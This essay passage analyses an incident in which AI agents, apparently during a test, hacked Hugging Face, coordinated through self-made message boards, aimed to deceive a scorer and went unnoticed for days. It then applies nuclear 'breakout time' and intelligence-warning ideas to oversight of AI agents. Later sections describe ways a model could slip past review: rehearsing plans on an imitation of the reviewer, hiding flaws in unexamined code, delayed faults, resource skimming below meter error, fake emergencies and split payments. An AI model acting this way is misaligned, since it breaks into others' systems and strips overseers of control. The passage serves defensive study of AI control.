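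The alarm of 19 July was also partly luck. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* explains that the agents that set it off had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. They belonged to a separate run and had found keys that the earlier agents left behind. The attack itself never triggered an alarm at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the next target could be a bank or a hospital, where a week's delay might do much more damage.

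### Would a quiet agent have left the same signs?

Most of the warnings arose because there were many agents and they were not cautious. They left a written record of the plan in their messages, crashed a service with their traffic, and stated in their reasoning what they wanted and why it was wrong. This behavior fits the "sordid stumble" prediction that badly behaved AI systems will give themselves away before they learn to hide. The case also shows that such mistakes protect people only if someone acts on them.

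A single patient agent would have needed no message board and caused no crash. The closest test of such an agent is the administrator access of 26 June, a serious step that drew little attention by itself. It went unnoticed for nine days, until the crash led responders to it, and without the crash it might have lasted much longer. This is only one example, from a system that OpenAI has since changed, but it suggests that detection depended heavily on the agents' carelessness.

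The agents also had a narrower aim than the ones that worry Bostrom. They were trying to pass a test, and most would have stopped running once it ended. They looked for ways to deceive the scorer because they expected it to reject their answers, and they mostly ignored people. Similar agents that expected a person to check their work might have put the same effort into deceiving that person. The July records don't show how well they would have done.

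### A warning shot or an outlier

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, later wrote in a personal capacity that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, but instead found a large group that divided up the work, passed projects on to successors and sometimes sacrificed their own tasks for the others. In the scenario Cotra fears, agents secretly run a lasting operation inside an AI company and draw newer models into it, while the company hands over more and more of its work. Cotra thought leading agents could probably set up such an operation within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, and doubted there would be another warning this clear.

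OpenAI agrees that the incident was a warning but calls it an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents coincided. In its preliminary tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new. The attack forced Hugging Face into an emergency response but did no major harm to its systems or customers.

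Cotra's "halfway" is an impression, and there is no agreed scale to check it against. To go from cheating on a test to holding power inside a company, agents would need aims that last beyond one run, and the July agents showed little sign of any. But "outlier" is too reassuring, because agents built message boards in May and June, and again within two days of the rebuild in July. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to do this since at least May, and agents from other companies have done it too.

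The hundredfold reduction is the best evidence for the cautious reading, but a reduction like that helps less when agents share what they find. It would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and in July a single agent found the working Hugging Face logins and posted them for all the others.

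## Watching means and reviewing acts when intent stays hidden

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down what they wanted. Another agent might leave no usable evidence of its intent, but its overseers could still limit what it can do and examine its decisive actions before they take effect. Nuclear inspectors have long faced the same problem, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, and inspectors cannot directly observe what a government intends.

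### One year from a bomb

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough nuclear material for one weapon. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) explains that it measures capacity, not intent, so even a country with no interest in a bomb has a breakout time. Other governments want it to be longer than the time they would need to detect a rush for a bomb and respond.

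Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran's breakout time was about two to three months. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), US negotiators had instructions to raise it to a year and keep it there for at least a decade. The 2015 agreement did this mainly through three limits. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest design. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate U-235, the isotope a bomb needs. For 15 years, Iran could not enrich uranium beyond 3.67% U-235 (weapons typically use about 90%) or stockpile more than 300 kg of enriched uranium.

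The Wisconsin Project's *Iran’s Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* shows where the year comes from. Producing enough material for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 4,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Each of Iran's old centrifuges supplied about 0.79 units a year, so the time needed was

4,000 / (5,060 × 0.79) ≈ 1 year.

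The limit on stocks was just as important. If Iran had started with 1,053 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, the same centrifuges would have had only about 955 units of work left and could have finished in 2.9 months. Defense One points out that negotiators could trade one limit against another, for example by allowing a larger stockpile but fewer centrifuges.

Other assumptions give different estimates. The Washington Institute puts the work at about 5,000 units and each centrifuge's output at 0.75 to 1 unit a year, which gives 12 to 16 months. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* gives only eight months, because Iran could have brought about 1,000 better centrifuges out of storage. US officials had assumed it would not, so their estimate of Iran's capacity depended on a guess about its behaviour.

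### How much warning inspectors get

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, plans its checks around conversion time, the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. Its safeguards glossary lists this as 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built the facilities it needs, tested its processes and made the rest of the bomb, so the inspection schedule allows for hidden preparation even if inspectors haven't found it.

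Cochran (2005) noted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the IAEA aimed to detect missing plutonium metal within a month, although a state might need only 7 to 10 days to use it. He considered even a month too short for diplomatic pressure to work.

Inspections also require access. JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium* reports that since the war of June 2025 the agency has been unable to say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. This includes 440 kg enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. A state may also avoid the inspected sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, US intelligence thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret facilities, known as "sneak-out".

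### Warnings that did not prevent an attack

A long breakout time helps only if people use it. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States could read secret Japanese codes and had many signs of danger. Wohlstetter (1962) showed in *Pearl Harbor* that these signs were scattered among several agencies. Some were lost among signals that pointed to an attack elsewhere, and bureaucracy and secrecy held back others. The signs were also ambiguous at the time, though they look unmistakable in hindsight.

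The absence of a signal can be a warning. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, calculate that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misinterpreted. An agent that suddenly writes much less than usual may also deserve attention, although it could have many innocent reasons for doing so.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) put more of the blame on leaders. He argued that they often dismiss correct warnings, and that reorganising the intelligence services cannot cure this. Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. Because of the false alarm in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lacked the credibility he needed in October. Betts also cites the paradox that a correct warning looks like a mistake if the attacker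 calls off the attack because it has lost the advantage of surprise. Overseers who revoke an agent's login in time may likewise have no evidence that they prevented harm.

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, combines these explanations by judging separately whether a warning was accurate and timely, whether it reached the right people, and whether they were receptive to it. OpenAI had problems with the last two before the Hugging Face attack. If Betts is right, overseers should decide how to respond before an alert arrives, as OpenAI has since done with its pause rule for severe alerts.

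### A breakout time for agents

An agent's means include its permissions, its credentials (such as passwords and access keys), its computing power and its persistent memory (whatever it can keep from one session to the next). Overseers can estimate how long the agent would need to cause a particular kind of harm with these means. Following the IAEA, they should assume that the agent has already finished and tested its plan.

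For example, an agent might need two logins to wipe out a company's customer records, one for the live database and one for the backups. If it holds both, its breakout time is a few seconds, whatever its intentions. If the company issues the backup login only 48 hours after a request and immediately notifies two employees, the breakout time is at least 48 hours. The overseers in the earlier example, who needed up to 32 hours to respond, could then stop the agent, but they might not if they read their logs only once a week.

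Limits on an agent's computing power should cover how much it can save up as well as how fast it receives more. An agent that needs 1,000 processor-hours to break an encryption key, and has 20 to spare each day, will take 50 days. If it has already saved 600 unused hours, it will take only 20 days. The Iran nuclear agreement similarly limited both centrifuges, which determine the rate of enrichment, and the stockpile of enriched uranium.

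An agent can use saved notes to continue its preparation in a later session. Overseers can delete these notes after each task, or let the agent store only text that people can read. Deleting them will also make an honest agent less useful, since it will have to relearn what it knew.

An agent can divert resources in amounts too small for overseers to measure reliably. Cochran describes the same problem at plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, where the accounts can be off by 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium that passes through. A plant that processes 80 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 1% plutonium, could lose 4 to 8 kg within that margin, and the IAEA counts 8 kg as enough for a bomb. Similarly, if an agent legitimately uses 2,000 processor-hours a day and the meter is accurate only to within 1%, the agent could divert 20 processor-hours a day without leaving a clear discrepancy.

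An agent can also accumulate permissions without anyone deciding that it should have so much power. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) reprints a 1979 essay by Albert Wohlstetter, Gregory Jones and Roberta Wohlstetter about how India obtained the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that was part of a civilian power programme. Other countries' help included shipments of heavy water, which some reactors need, and training for small numbers of engineers. Middle-ranking officials could approve such transfers, which were small enough to reassure anyone more senior who looked at them.

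A company may give an agent access to a calendar in March, a code repository in May and the payment system in July, each for a good reason. The person who approves the July request should ask what the agent could do with all three together, not just whether it needs the payment system.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, and removing material from a store leaves less behind, whereas copying a password leaves the original in place. An inventory of the credentials a company has issued to an agent can also miss the most important ones. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database used a login token it had found on disk, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face used logins that nobody had given them. Overseers need to know which credentials an agent can reach, which is much harder to establish than which ones it was issued.

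Analysts also knew roughly how fast Iran could work, because more than a decade of inspection reports had recorded the output of its oldest centrifuges. A new AI model has no comparable record, and an update could make it much faster overnight. An estimate that an agent would need a week might therefore be badly wrong even if the agent's permissions hadn't changed.

Knowledge is harder still to limit. US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had the technical ability to build a nuclear bomb. The Arms Control Association notes that restrictions can lengthen the time Iran would need to build one but cannot undo what the country knows. An agent's skills are in its model's weights, so each new copy has them. Its plan may exist only as a tendency to reach the same conclusions again, in which case overseers have no file to find or delete.

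A state with enough enriched uranium still has to build a weapon, which former US officials have estimated would take Iran about a year. That gives other governments another chance to intervene, although this stage is easier to hide than enrichment. An AI agent with a finished plan and the right login may need only seconds to act, so almost all of the delay has to come from limits on its means.

A short breakout time is also poor evidence of bad aims. Iran's breakout time had fallen to between three and six months by June 2020, yet the State Department assessed that Iran was not engaged in the key activities needed to design and develop a nuclear weapon. If overseers find that an agent could do great damage within minutes, they have a reason to reduce its permissions, but not to conclude that it is plotting.

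Such limits work best when the agent needs something scarce that someone else controls, such as money, processors in a guarded data centre or a login that only one system can issue. They offer little protection against an agent that can do harm with the means it needs for its ordinary work, for example by giving bad advice to someone powerful.

### Twenty hours for one action

Reviewing an action before it takes effect is a second line of defence, and it takes much less work when the agent acts rarely. If an agent takes five decisive actions a month and each gets 20 hours of expert attention, the total is 100 hours, less than one person's full-time work. Reviewing 10,000 actions as carefully would take 200,000 hours a month, or about 1,250 full-time experts.

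The experts can use their 20 hours to test the action on a copy of the system, look for simpler alternatives, and find out what would happen if the agent's assumptions were wrong. The engineers behind the Perseverance drives could test Claude's commands on a virtual rover, so they did not have to reconstruct all of its reasoning.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each misses 30% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%. But if half of each reviewer's misses are cases that neither could have caught with the information available, the pair will still miss about 18%. A reviewer who has different information, or who starts from the action rather than the agent's explanation, may therefore help more than one who reads the same file.

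Reviewers may also disagree. Betts calls devil's advocacy and other ways of multiplying opinions mixed blessings, and notes that non-expert leaders struggle to judge between experts who disagree. A simple rule for irreversible actions is that either reviewer can stop one until somebody has answered the objection. This will block some good actions, but it spares a manager from settling a technical dispute quickly.

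### Waiting, staging and undoing

A waiting period is a fixed delay between the decision to act and the action taking effect. It gives reviewers time to work and other people a chance to notice a problem. A customer who is told that their records will be deleted in two days may know something the reviewers don't. The delay does little good if nobody hears about the pending action, or if the agent can cancel the notices.

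Staged execution limits the damage from a mistake. An agent updating 10,000 servers might first update 100 and wait a day. If the update disables one server in ten, the company will lose about ten servers instead of a thousand. However, this test will miss a fault that appears only when every server runs the new version, or only on a later date. A malicious agent could design the fault that way, which would be a small-scale treacherous turn.

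Reversible execution lets people undo an action after it happens. A company can hide records before erasing them, or keep the old version of a program ready to restart. Railway combines this with a waiting period in its 48-hour undo, which now also covers deletions by agents. The agent sees its request succeed at once, but people can still recover the data.

Nobody can take back a published secret or an email that someone has read. Some actions also become harder to reverse as other people rely on them. For example, restoring last month's accounts may mean throwing away a month of legitimate transactions. People therefore need to be able to undo an action for longer than it takes them to notice the harm, and a sabotaged record may go unnoticed for much more than 48 hours.

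### A reviewer with far less time than the planner

The main objection to this kind of review is that an expert with a few hours cannot find the flaw in a plan to which an AI gave far more thought. At the rate used earlier, an agent can write about 45 million words of reasoning in a week. An expert who spent all 20 hours reading would read about 300,000 words, less than 1% of the total.

Some plans are much easier to check than to make, so a reviewer can ignore the planner's reasoning and intent, provided that the check covers everything that matters. It takes some effort to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 do. A timetable for a large school may take weeks to make, yet a simple program can check that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. Similarly, a program can check a formal proof regardless of how anyone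 discovered it.

Checking an agent's work against its requirements fails when the harm lies in a side effect. A school timetable could satisfy every rule and still leave one building empty each Thursday afternoon, making it easier to burgle. A software update could pass all its tests and still contain a security flaw in its password reset. The reviewer has no list of everything that should not happen, so the check covers only the problems somebody thought to look for.

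Reading the whole update may also take too long. If it has 50,000 lines, an expert who can properly examine 300 lines an hour will cover only 12% of it in 20 hours. An agent that knows which parts experts usually examine can put the weakness somewhere else.

The agent could also test its plans on an imitation of the reviewer. Suppose that the reviewer rejects 95% of harmful plans, and that the imitation matches the reviewer's decision 90% of the time, whether that decision is to approve or reject. If the agent drafts many harmful plans and submits only one that the imitation approves, the chance that the real reviewer approves it rises from 5% to about 32%. A reviewer who catches most ordinary mistakes can therefore be much worse at catching plans chosen to pass review. Changing reviewers and keeping some of their tests secret would make the imitation less accurate.

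The reviewer's best answer to the objection is to refuse plans that nobody can check. They can require the agent to divide a 50,000-line update into small parts, explain why each is necessary and supply tests that other people can run. The agent then has to show that its action is acceptable, rather than the reviewer having to prove it harmful. However, some excellent plans are hard to explain, and an organisation that rejects them all will lose much of the benefit of a very capable agent.

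Limits on means also make review easier. If the updated program cannot open network connections or read customer records, the reviewer can set aside a whole class of side effects without foreseeing each one. The program could still do harm within its permitted functions, and a skilled planner may be able to hide that harm from a careful expert. The objection is therefore partly right. Review protects well where people can state and check what an acceptable result is, but much less well where the result affects a large system they do not fully understand.

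### The price of delay and of wrong labels

Delaying actions for review can be expensive. If each hour of waiting costs a company $1,000, a 48-hour wait and 20 hours of review at $200 an hour cost $52,000 per action. If the review always catches actions that would cause a $50 million loss, this is worth spending when at least one action in about 1,000 would do so. If the review catches only half of them, the threshold rises to about one in 500.

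Waiting for a full review can be dangerous, for example when an agent wants to close a security hole that intruders are already using. Overseers therefore need a faster procedure for emergencies, but an agent might invent an emergency to avoid the full review. It would be safer to limit the fast procedure to a short list of reversible actions, such as disconnecting a server, and to require the full review for everything else.

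The review also depends on identifying the decisive actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, five of them decisive, and a filter catches four of these but also flags 1% of the rest. The experts would have about 104 actions to review, which would take 2,080 hours instead of the 100 needed for the five decisive ones, and one decisive action would go ahead without review. Flagging actions only because they are irreversible would not solve this. At the 0.8% rate that Anthropic found in its customers' tool calls, 10,000 calls would include 80 irreversible ones, many of them as ordinary as sending an email.

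The agent should not be the only judge of which actions are decisive. The PocketOS agent misjudged what its deletion would affect, so it would probably have labelled the request as routine. A rule based on the system the action affects, such as one covering any deletion on a service that also holds backups, would not have depended on the agent's judgment.

A large harm can also consist of many small actions. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes enough material for a bomb at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes the same amount little by little. It checks for protracted diversion by balancing the accounts over a whole period. A company that reviews only payments above $10,000 would miss an agent that moved a million dollars in 1,000 payments of $1,000. If the company also limited unreviewed payments to a total of $50,000 a month, the agent could make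 only 50 of them a month without review. This works because payments can be added up. Small changes to a program have no comparable total, and they may be harmless until the last one makes the others dangerous.
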